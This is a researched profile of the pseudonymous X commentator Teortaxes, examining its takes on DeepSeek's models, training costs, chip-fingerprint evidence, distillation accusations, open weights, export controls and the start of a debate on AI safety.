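# Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex), commentator on DeepSeek and Chinese AI

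## What is the Teortaxes account, and who pays attention to it?

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous account on X (formerly Twitter) that comments on artificial intelligence, especially the Chinese lab DeepSeek and models that anyone can download and run. The account is openly partisan. In its profile, it calls itself DeepSeek's "stan #1" since 2023 ("stan" is slang for an obsessive fan) and says the race is not between the USA and China. It had about 69,300 followers in July 2026.

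Teortaxes says it was a DeepSeek fan in 2023, which would make it an early one, since the lab was founded that year. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the lab before December 2024. Teortaxes was certainly arguing about DeepSeek by the end of 2024, because Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the account in *DeepSeek v3* (2024), before most people outside the field had heard of the company.

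### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek came out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. DeepSeek became known partly for giving its models away. Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) likens to billions or trillions of numerical dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. American labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so people can use GPT or Claude without ever having a copy of the model. A lab that practises open weights posts them publicly, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately or modify it.

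V3, released in December 2024, is one of the three DeepSeek releases that matter most for following the account. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model, which is roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. That figure covers the computing for training, and the lab's actual spending is disputed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treats the figure as a challenge to common assumptions about what advanced AI requires. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists among its contributors Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder and the "Wenfeng" of Teortaxes's posts.

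R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, called it the first to publicly match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Mowshowitz described the method in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), and it is simpler than many people had guessed. DeepSeek started from the V3 base model, which only predicts text, and gave it problems to solve. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and received rewards for getting the answer right and for putting the reasoning between the proper markers. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself, but it grew longer as training went on. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a small set of examples at the start, further stages of training,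 and a check that the model kept to one language.

DeepSeek then used R1 to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The term comes up often in arguments about Chinese AI because critics suspect Chinese labs of distilling American models without permission.

R1 was also much cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. It cost around $0.55 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.19 for a million of output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. DeepSeek's app went to the top of the app store, technology shares fell, and people in Washington began to argue about export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might be speeding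 China up by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power. Ball thought R1 did not invalidate the controls. Teortaxes takes a side in this debate in much of what the account posts.

V4 did not come out until April 2026, after several smaller updates. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two preview versions has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and a context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of a million tokens. He thought it was the largest open-weight model at the time. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) placed V4 ahead of the other Chinese open models at release. DeepSeek's own paper put it three to six months behind the best models anywhere, and ChinaTalk suspected that the real gap was wider.

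### What the account posts

The account consists of short posts and replies, translations of Chinese material, readings of technical papers, and many jokes. Much of it reaches people outside X only when others quote it.

The account is most useful for its short technical judgements. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, Teortaxes wrote that the model seemed to have the same performance ceiling as R1-0528, the May update of R1. Teortaxes thought the main change was that DeepSeek had merged its chat and reasoning models into one that needed at most half as many reasoning tokens, and took the release for a "trial balloon" before V4. Mowshowitz printed the post in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* (2025) directly under the company's announcement, as the first outside reaction. The article also reports scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis of 60 for V3.1 and 59 for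 R1, which fit Teortaxes's assessment.

Teortaxes also argues with people who have criticised DeepSeek. In December 2024, V3 did badly on AidanBench, a test that penalises a model for repeating itself. Teortaxes told Aidan McLau, who works on the test, that the idea was "genius, sure" but that the benchmark was the problem, since it combined several dimensions into one number. A sceptic will notice that Teortaxes, a DeepSeek fan, criticised the test just after V3 did badly on it, but the objection is substantive and can be judged on its merits. Other posts share industry news, such as a tip that a hosting company was selling overnight computing at a discount.

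Teortaxes's jokes make it risky to take the posts literally. In a run of posts about R1 in January 2025, Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek's next step was to put together a 32,000-node cluster and go "BRRRR", that longer context was the lab's top priority for V4, and that one could model the Chinese Communist Party as part of a "Washingtonian 4D chess game". The last is presumably sarcasm about how little Beijing was doing for its best lab, but the remark about V4 reads like information. Nothing in the posts distinguishes the two, and readers who see them only as quotations have even less context.

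In December 2025 Teortaxes complained that the three big American labs were "neurotically benchmaxxing" coding and agentic tasks. To benchmaxx normally means to tune a model for test scores at the expense of real ability, and another user wondered whether the American models were cheating. Teortaxes replied that the term was loose and that "usemaxxed" would be more accurate, because the labs had tuned their models for the things customers do with them. This is close to a compliment, so the first post is misleading when quoted alone.

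A profile from July 2026 tried to measure the account's subjects by running 198 posts through a machine classifier, which assigned 20.3% of them to the US–China race, 19% to benchmarks, 18.5% to Chinese models and 15.8% to DeepSeek. The figures suggest that the account writes about more than DeepSeek, but they show little else reliably. With so small a sample, each share could be off by five or six percentage points, which is enough to change the order. The categories also overlap, since a post comparing the scores of DeepSeek's latest model and an American one fits all four. Three of the four percentages don't correspond to any whole number of posts out of 198, so the software must have weighted the posts or divided by some other total.

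### Who reads it

The account's followers include researchers at leading AI labs, but it is hard to tell how much influence this reflects. They may follow it for early news from China, for the jokes, or to keep an eye on an opponent. The follower list doesn't show which posts they read or whether they believed them.

Mowshowitz's articles are much better evidence, because they show how he used the posts. He has quoted Teortaxes on V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2, and the account also appears in *On Kimi K3* (2026), an article about a rival Chinese model. He is not an ally, since he thinks releasing the weights of ever more capable models is dangerous and calls DeepSeek irresponsible.

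Mowshowitz's article on R1 is the clearest example of a critical reader weighing Teortaxes's claims. DeepSeek had acknowledged in its paper that R1 was weak at calling outside software functions, conversations over many turns, complex role-play and producing output in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The lab also had not optimised it for software engineering. Teortaxes said these gaps were not signs of a deep limitation, since the features were relatively easy to add and DeepSeek had left them out for lack of resources, mainly compute. Mowshowitz wrote "I buy the claim", except that he found it unclear how good the model could get at role-play. Later in the article he relied on the same judgement when he dismissed the missing features as unimportant.

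Mowshowitz accepted a claim about familiar engineering work but not Teortaxes's extrapolation that, with enough compute, DeepSeek could match o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, within a month. He answered that this did not seem safe to assume, though he could not rule it out. Teortaxes probably gained credibility about DeepSeek's strengths by also acknowledging its weaknesses, conceding in the same article that o1 was "clearly substantially ahead" of R1 and describing how R1 lost track of who had said what in a long exchange.

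*On Kimi K3* relays an observation, also from Teortaxes, that R1-0528 had fixed the problems listed in the R1 paper, which would support the original claim. Mowshowitz's readers thus got both the claim and the later evidence for it from the same account, although DeepSeek's announcement of V3.1 independently lists better function calling among the new features.

The one documented case of Teortaxes changing what somebody did dates from December 2025 and concerns DeepSeek V3.2. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* (2025), Mowshowitz reports that Teortaxes had "threatened to bully" him if he did not read the technical paper, and that he then read it. He admits that he lacked the expertise to appreciate the technical parts. He also asked Teortaxes what to make of the release, and Teortaxes told him that nothing new had happened and he could sleep well. Teortaxes had called V3.2 "frontier"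 except in coding and agentic work, but Mowshowitz concluded that it was a good, cheap model and not a frontier one.

The same article suggests that the account is quoted so often partly because few other people report on DeepSeek's models. Mowshowitz had asked his readers for experiences with V3.2 and received almost none. The only strong praise he could find was an exchange between Teortaxes, whom he introduces as a "perennial whale (DeepSeek) advocate", and two other users. (The whale is DeepSeek's logo.) The response to V3.1 had been similar, with well over 90% of the people who opened his polls clicking through to the results without voting. Teortaxes tries every DeepSeek release and has an opinion on it within hours or days, so the account is quoted as much for lack of other testers as for the quality of its opinions.

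Other evidence of attention to the account is weaker. AINews, a digest of online AI discussion, has tagged it in many issues, under two spellings of the handle, including some that had little to do with China, such as one about an Anthropic funding round. But AINews (2026) says it checked 544 Twitter accounts for a single issue in April 2026, and its tags often list Teortaxes among a dozen or more names. Posts from the account also appear in archives of Techmeme, a news site that gathers social media reactions beneath each headline. The archive's count of these posts includes duplicates, so it overstates how often the editors chose one. The essayist Gwern Branwen's reading list on DeepSeek, the *'DeepSeek' directory*, includes two entries under the account's handle alongside research papers and press reports. Branwen chose them deliberately, which is stronger evidence than a tag, but the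 list has dozens of entries.

All this shows that people who follow Chinese AI closely read the account, but no researcher, investor or official appears to have said publicly that it led them to train a model differently, move money or draft a rule. Writers rarely credit the account by name. The two places where one would most expect it are ChinaTalk and Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, but no clear example has surfaced in either or in academic papers. Criticism by name is about as rare and consists mostly of replies on X. In January 2025, for instance, the writer Zack Davis asked Teortaxes what the safety plan was for a training scheme with no humans in the loop. Mowshowitz is the exception, having both credited and criticized the account by name, so most of the public evidence for its influence comes from his newsletter.

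## How does Teortaxes judge DeepSeek and other Chinese labs?

Teortaxes, a self-declared DeepSeek stan, is harder on the company's models than one would expect, but much softer on the company itself. Disputes over two models, DeepSeek's chips and its Chinese rivals all show some of this pattern, and in most of them there is now evidence to check the account's judgement against.

### V3 and AidanBench

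V3 scored about as well as the leading American models on most standard tests in December 2024, but then came 22nd on AidanBench. That test repeatedly asks a model the same open-ended question, and the model must give a new answer each time. The run ends when an answer makes no sense or is too similar to an earlier one, and the final score doesn't show which happened.

Teortaxes complained that on this test a model with little variety "will get dunked on" however well it follows instructions in normal use. But in the exchange, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *DeepSeek v3*, Teortaxes also called all DeepSeek models "very repetitive". In Teortaxes's account, the model starts a new attempt by copying the start of the last one, which makes the next attempt even more similar, and it can keep repeating itself even when it is close to the solution. Teortaxes considered this "a huge defect" and had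 hoped that DeepSeek would fix it by V3. Teortaxes wondered whether two of the lab's signature techniques were to blame. One is multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier text. The other is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same problem against one another.

Aidan McLau and Teortaxes disagreed about what the repetition meant. McLau agreed with another user that the test was detecting mode collapse, in which a model loses the ability to produce varied output. Teortaxes thought V3 could still produce varied output, and that DeepSeek was behind Western labs at the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The evidence was that V2.5, an earlier model, would sometimes break out of a loop if the user threatened to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. This is only an anecdote, but it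 is relevant because a threat in a prompt can't restore an ability that the model has lost. Teortaxes also guessed that forbidding V3 to reuse the first line of its previous answer might raise its score by "a few hundred points", which anyone running the benchmark could have tested.

Teortaxes also suggested that McLau could test the theory by reporting coherence and novelty scores separately. If V3 scored low on both, Teortaxes wrote, "my hypothesis is bogus, probably". If it scored low only on novelty, repetition would be the cause. Nobody in the exchange produced the separate scores.

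Mowshowitz did not accept that the benchmark was the problem. He thought V3 was presumably far better than its AidanBench rank, but that the rank reflected a real weakness. He also pointed out that most benchmarks reward a single right answer, so a model that always gives its safest answer will do better on them than it does in practice. If so, V3's other scores overstated its ability, and a test like AidanBench was a useful correction. This is the stronger argument, and Teortaxes's reply about merged scores doesn't address it.

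Part of Teortaxes's case also looks wrong. Teortaxes had the impression that V3 was "genuinely sonnet-tier in instruction-following", meaning as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The same article quotes a user called Anton, who gave several models 10,000 short prompts to test whether they would use or avoid certain words or end in a certain format. V3 scored 51.7%, Sonnet 64.9% and Meta's Llama 3.3 59%. This was a single private test of a narrow skill, but it is much better evidence than an impression.

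Still, Teortaxes admits faults in DeepSeek's models. When another user complained that V3 got stuck repeating itself forever, Teortaxes agreed that such "doom loops" were DeepSeek's "most atrocious failure mode" and gave them as a reason for not using the lab's own web interface much.

### R1 against o1

A month later, DeepSeek reported in its paper that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, and some outside results supported this. On PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, R1 did about as well as o1-preview, the early version of o1, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. Teortaxes still considered o1 clearly better. Asked where the difference lay, Teortaxes named iterative work, in which a person and a model go back and forth over the same problem, and said that R1 would mistake its own earlier statements for the user's. The title of a 2025 analysis by Polshkov, listed in Branwen's *‘DeepSeek’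 directory*, similarly states that R1 is not on par with o1 and that the difference is qualitative.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts the user wrote and which the assistant wrote. R1's reasoning training mostly gave it a single problem and rewarded a right answer, so the model presumably had little reason to learn to keep track of the speakers, which may explain the confusion.

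Teortaxes's remedy was what the account called multi-agent training. One copy of the model, the Prompter, would set tasks for a second copy, the Solver, and keep sending it follow-ups. The Solver would work on the tasks with software tools, and reinforcement learning would improve the model as the two copies interacted in a tight loop. Teortaxes expected the model to develop "an ego boundary" because each copy would constantly have to deal with messages that were not its own. Teortaxes said that honest reinforcement learning for long conversations or agentic work was impossible without such a setup.

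The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. It offers a reason for R1's weakness in conversations over many turns, which DeepSeek itself admitted. But the proposal, at least as *On DeepSeek’s r1* quotes it, leaves out the difficult part, which is what to reward the Prompter for. A Prompter rewarded when the Solver succeeds will learn to set easy tasks, and one rewarded when the Solver fails can set impossible ones. When Zack Davis raised the question of safety, Teortaxes added only that both copies should have incentives to be "very nice". Mowshowitz thought the training was worth trying but had no idea how well it would work. It is unclear whether anything like the loop contributed to the fixes that Teortaxes later credited to the May update.

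In the same article, Teortaxes gives DeepSeek advice that one would not expect from a fan. Liang might urgently need "1000 more engineers" for the next model, Teortaxes wrote, as well as more chips, and "Not geniuses and wizards" either. The engineers would do the dull work of producing many varied tasks with checkable answers, and the filters to go with them. The advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with another post from the same days, in which Teortaxes declared that a strong base model plus GRPO was "the whole recipe" and that the remaining engineering was not very important. If that were true, DeepSeek should not urgently need a thousand more engineers. The advice about engineers looks more like a considered view, since Teortaxes tied it to a specific weakness at DeepSeek.

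### What V3 cost, and on which chips

The famous cost figure for V3, usually given as $5.5 or $5.6 million, is the number of chip-hours used in training multiplied by an assumed rental price. Liu and colleagues report that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market. They assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, took about 2.66 million of those hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

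The paper says that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. In a follow-up article in January 2025, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz added to the list of omissions the engineers, the data, the step from V3 to R1, and the cluster, which DeepSeek had assembled and tuned for its own purposes instead of renting. A user he quotes put the price of an H100 at $25,000. At that price, 2,048 chips alone would cost about $51 million. Nathan Lambert estimated that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million, and possibly more than $1 billion. Mowshowitz had accepted an estimate of $2–3 million for the step from V3 to R1, but DeepSeek gave a figure of $294,000 when it published its R1 work in *Nature* in September 2025.

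V3 still looked suspiciously cheap to many people. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 30.84 million chip-hours on the better H100, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. In January 2025 a rumour spread that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China, and could not admit it. Teortaxes called this a "conspiracy theory" and predicted that people with large platforms who repeated it would lose standing in technically literate circles, where "they'll be recognized as frauds". The account also shared an estimate of the computing V3 had needed, with the summary "ofc it checks out, Whale Will Never Lie To Us".

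DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours seems plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the stated time, each chip would have to perform about 330 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

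This calculation relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, which nobody outside the company can verify. The check in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) is more useful because it starts from V3's parameters, which anyone who downloads the weights can count. It applies a standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter to estimate that an efficient lab would have used 13.4 trillion tokens. From that it predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

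None of this addresses the rumour, however, which was about how many chips DeepSeek owned. Teortaxes had estimated how many it used for one model. If 50,000 chips had worked on V3 for the same 54 days, they would have done about 24 times the reported amount of computing, which is very hard to believe for a model this size. Teortaxes was right about the training run, but a lab can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them, so the estimate doesn't show how many DeepSeek owned.

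Mowshowitz also believed DeepSeek's figure for the run, but he called the post "an uncharacteristically naive take". He thought that it was laughable to say an AI company would never lie, and that people who make even provably false claims about AI do not in practice get a reputation as frauds. His first objection may miss a joke, since "Whale Will Never Lie To Us", with its capitals, reads like a parody of a creed, and the post gave an actual estimate. His second objection holds up much better, because accusations about DeepSeek's chips continued and reached the top of the US government.

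In February 2026, US officials claimed that DeepSeek had trained its new model, presumably V4, which came out in April, on Blackwell chips. Blackwell is Nvidia's successor to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and exporting these chips to China requires an American licence. Teortaxes called the claim "bullshit". The officials had published no technical evidence, so there was good reason to doubt the claim, but not enough to be sure it was false. By June, officials were worried that Chinese companies had obtained the chips through subsidiaries abroad, using a gap in the rules, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026).

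The technical evidence came in November 2026 from *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an Unemployment Labs study by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI. A model's weights start as random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern survive training. DePue recovered the traces from published weights and searched about six trillion combinations of settings for ones that would reproduce them. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips, while V3 matched Hopper chips.

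The evidence is strong. In a search that large, the best match produced by chance should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random noise), while the weakest match among the six models in which DePue found Blackwell traces reached 49 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose makers had disclosed it. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies all matched Hopper, so the method does not find Blackwell in every model. For the smaller version of V4, DePue reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out the one alternative he knew of, specially configured AMD hardware.

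So Teortaxes was probably wrong to call the claim that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells "bullshit". He could still be right, because the fingerprint shows only which chips created the initial weights, although it is natural to infer that the same chips did the training. DePue also says he can't tell where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law, but those questions concern smuggling, which is a separate accusation.

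The study supports Teortaxes a little in the older dispute. DePue estimates that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, in line with the 2,048 it disclosed, although this estimate too relies on the reported amount of training text. The fingerprint can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it can't be used to tell whether DeepSeek had H100s.

### Other Chinese labs

Also in February 2026, three Chinese labs faced an accusation that Teortaxes used to compare them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The labs' shares of the exchanges were very unequal.

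| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Teortaxes read these counts as a measure of how serious each lab was, presumably meaning that the lab that copied least was the most serious. That reading strongly favors DeepSeek, since Moonshot's count is about 23 times as high as DeepSeek's and MiniMax's is about 87 times as high.

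The counts can't support so strong a conclusion. They cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected on its own models, so a lab that had copied from OpenAI or Google instead would not appear in them. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, which gave it an unusually good view of that lab. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it supports export controls and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. It has not published the logs behind its numbers.

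Some exchanges are also more valuable than others. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Both are valuable to a lab building reasoning models, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, though few compared with MiniMax's, would help considerably. Mowshowitz noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek had needed only about 800,000 samples to turn other companies' models into reasoning models, and that one researcher had beaten o1-preview with 17,000.

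Later results don't support the ranking either. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, K3 placed above the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). DeepSeek said its own V4, released three months earlier, was several months behind the best models. Moonshot may have got there partly by copying Claude, but then the counts measure how much a lab relied on Claude, and a lab can rely on it heavily and still be serious.

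Teortaxes is not alone in rating DeepSeek highly among Chinese labs. In the summer of 2025, Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* sorted 19 labs by the quality and quantity of their open releases and put DeepSeek at the top. The ranking assesses published work, the kind of contribution Teortaxes cares about most, rather than ability.

By that standard, Alibaba's Qwen deserves much credit too. In March 2026 Teortaxes praised Qwen for keeping open models alive, though the account has also forecast its decline. DeepSeek's own work provides good evidence for the praise. Among the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1, those built on Qwen did clearly better on benchmarks than those built on Llama.

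### Where the loyalty shows

Teortaxes's loyalty to DeepSeek shows mostly in what the account takes on trust. Anyone can test a model, and when Teortaxes found that DeepSeek's models repeated themselves or forgot who was speaking, the account said so, sometimes more bluntly than DeepSeek's critics. Outsiders can't inspect a company's chips or its accounts with a competitor in the same way. On those questions Teortaxes gave DeepSeek the benefit of the doubt and was rude to people who didn't, which worked out well for the V3 training run and badly for V4. The praise of Qwen is only modest evidence that Teortaxes can be generous to a rival lab, because DeepSeek had itself built on Qwen, which also served the cause of open weights.

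## What does Teortaxes argue about US–China competition and AI safety?

Teortaxes's loyalty to DeepSeek is partly political. In the profile, Teortaxes writes that the real race pits "humans and AGIs" against the centralisation of power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Teortaxes doesn't seem to have argued this at length, so readers have to piece the position together from short posts and guess at some of the reasoning.

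### Why Teortaxes wants open weights

Teortaxes's clearest statement on the subject is a December 2025 post that Mowshowitz reprinted in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*. Teortaxes thought DeepSeek could eventually reproduce any lab's results on a small budget, and so would probably be the first to make AGI open source, though Teortaxes did not expect it to reach AGI first. The post said that "stealing fire from definitely-not-gods will continue until human autonomy improves". This alludes to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity, and the "definitely-not-gods" are presumably the American labs.

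Teortaxes probably reasons roughly as follows. If the first company to build very powerful AI keeps the weights to itself, everyone else can use the AI only on terms set by that company or by whichever government can give it orders. But if another lab publishes something similar a few months later, the leader's power over everyone else doesn't last long. On this view DeepSeek can come second as long as it stays close behind and keeps publishing, which would explain why such a devoted fan can cheerfully predict that it will. By the same reasoning, a secret Chinese lead would be as bad as a secret American one, though Teortaxes doesn't say so outright in the quoted posts.

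Teortaxes worries that access to a closed model depends on a government's goodwill, and events in June 2026 are a good example. Amazon told the White House that month about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Anthropic's model Fable. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, which is not about Teortaxes, the White House then put Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic pulled both products entirely. Users lost access because of a dispute they had no part in, which could not have happened to anyone running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's V4.

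It is less clear that publishing weights gives power to ordinary people. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, argued in January 2025 that free weights don't distribute power to all of humanity but "to the compute-rich". The size of DeepSeek's models supports this. The larger version of V4 is an 865-gigabyte download, according to Willison, and hardly anyone has a home computer that could run it well. Mowshowitz, who quotes Roon in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (2025), agreed that compute would still matter but thought that who had access to the best models also mattered a great deal. That seems right, because when a lab publishes its weights, many companies can host the model and none of them can take it away from everybody. This does reduce central control, but it moves power from one company to perhaps a few dozen rather than to ordinary people.

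The plan also depends on DeepSeek continuing to publish. Before R1 came out, Liang told an interviewer that the company would not go closed: "We believe having a strong technical ecosystem first is more important." In *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz took the word "first" to mean that openness was a way of attracting talent and building an ecosystem, and that DeepSeek might close up once it had something to protect, as OpenAI did. He also asked R1 to check the translation, and its answer was that the original Chinese leaned towards a permanent commitment. DeepSeek released V4 under the permissive MIT licence, so Liang has kept his word so far. But no one outside the company can hold him to it, which makes relying on DeepSeek awkward for a movement against centralised power.

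### The Chinese state

Shortly after R1 came out in January 2025, Teortaxes wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "is blind to this and will remain blind", referring to the simple recipe behind R1 and how much further Teortaxes thought it could go with more compute.

The first half of the claim was probably right. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Washington Post that DeepSeek had not been the "chosen one" among Chinese start-ups. Many others had received more government money and contracts, and he thought DeepSeek had largely taken the government by surprise. Mowshowitz agreed, writing in *On DeepSeek's r1* that the party was "asleep at the wheel" and that the release was not part of any Beijing strategy.

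The second half is harder to judge. Beijing embraced DeepSeek within days of the panic over its app, and by December 2025 Mowshowitz was reporting that the Chinese state was promoting the lab's models abroad, especially in poorer countries. But a government can be proud of a national champion without believing it is close to AGI. DeepSeek was still short of money in the spring of 2026, when, according to insiders quoted by ChinaTalk, it opened up to outside investors so it could train larger models and keep its staff. If Beijing had understood what Teortaxes thought it was missing, it would presumably have provided the money itself. This is weak evidence, since DeepSeek may not have wanted state money.

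DeepSeek might not have wanted official attention because, as Sheehan said, it is a "double-edged sword" that brings both resources and political scrutiny. Teortaxes's January 2025 post reads like a complaint that Beijing was neglecting its best lab, but someone who opposes the centralisation of power should be glad of the neglect, because a party that believed in AGI would be unlikely to let DeepSeek give it away. The economist Tyler Cowen believed DeepSeek when it said it wanted open-source AGI for everyone, and asked at the time how the party would counter it. Mowshowitz thought open-source AGI was incompatible with the party's aims, since anyone can run a published model without the censorship that DeepSeek applies in its own app. Teortaxes doesn't appear to have answered Cowen's question.

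In 2026 Teortaxes wrote that the party could probably steal the weights of an advanced AI, but that others could too. A thief who copied the weights from a lab's servers would have the finished model without paying to train it. American officials and labs usually discuss this as a Chinese threat. By mentioning others, Teortaxes presumably meant that secrecy is an unreliable way for anyone to keep a lead over any rival.

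This is a fair point about how easily a lead can be lost, but theft does little for the cause of open weights. A spy agency that steals a model will keep it to itself, so two or three powerful organisations will have the same AI instead of one, and the public will have no more access than before. The post is an equally good argument for much better security at labs. It also conflicts slightly with the earlier post, since a government has to know that a model is worth stealing before it steals it. Perhaps Teortaxes had a higher opinion of the party's understanding by then.

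### Export controls

In the posts that other writers have quoted, Teortaxes doesn't clearly say whether the US should keep its export controls, but is much more explicit that chips matter. In January 2025 Teortaxes thought DeepSeek could match o3 within a month "if they had the compute". In December 2025 Teortaxes called V3.2's weakness at agentic tasks a "somewhat trivial issue of compute" and perhaps of training environments, which Teortaxes also considered mostly a matter of compute.

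If this is right, the controls work, at least in the sense that they slow DeepSeek down. Teortaxes dislikes the American lead that the controls protect but agrees with their supporters about how they work. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who favours stricter enforcement, made a very similar case in January 2025. He pointed out that reasoning models need more compute because they generate trillions of tokens during training, and that Liang himself had named chip controls as DeepSeek's biggest obstacle. Hammond also predicted that the controls would only start to bind properly in 2025 and 2026, because they were then barely one chip generation old.

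V4 was the first big test of this. Its reception was mixed, and worse than DeepSeek's fans had hoped. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) reported that V4 had "landed flat", clearly lagged behind the leading American models, and might not even beat the best Chinese ones. Willison was more positive, calling it "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has argued that the controls are working.

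There is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of compute. The insiders quoted by ChinaTalk said the lab had put off training V4 to generate images and other media mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. They also described a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was struggling to adapt to different chips. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* also cites DeepSeek's frequent service disruptions, and reports that Zhipu, another Chinese lab, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the previous daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

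But chips were not the only problem. The same insiders said that people inside DeepSeek disagreed about the direction of training and that Liang made demands that were hard to reconcile with the work. If DeepSeek also trained V4 on Blackwells, as the traces in its weights suggest, then the controls failed to keep those chips out and the model still came out behind. A supporter of the controls can say that even imperfect ones are hard to get around, and a critic can say that the delay had more to do with DeepSeek's own mistakes, but V4 alone isn't enough evidence to decide between them.

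The size of the lag is also inconclusive evidence. Mowshowitz estimated in December 2025 that DeepSeek had been about eight months behind all along. If that and DeepSeek's own figure of three to six months for V4 are both right, the gap shrank while the controls were in force. But ChinaTalk doubted DeepSeek's figure, and DeepSeek said in its V3.2 paper that open models had been falling further behind closed ones since R1.

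Teortaxes's larger argument depends more on whether the gap is growing than on whether it is four months or eight. A follower six months behind can still keep the leader's power in check, provided that the gap doesn't grow and that six months is too short for the leader to do something irreversible. Reports in November 2026 that new American chip rules may delay models from Zhipu and Moonshot therefore weaken the argument, even though they don't concern DeepSeek. They suggest that Washington can slow down several open-weight labs at once.

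### "Very nice" models

Teortaxes's best-known exchange about safety took place in January 2025, after the post proposing that two copies of a DeepSeek model train each other. Teortaxes had added "RLHF dies in 2025". In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It is one of the main ways labs make models behave, so Zack Davis asked what would happen to safety if humans were no longer involved. He said one didn't have to be "an ideological doomer" to worry, and suggested that the reply might be either an alignment plan, meaning a plan for giving the model the goals its makers intend, or an argument that a faithful chain of thought made the problem easy.

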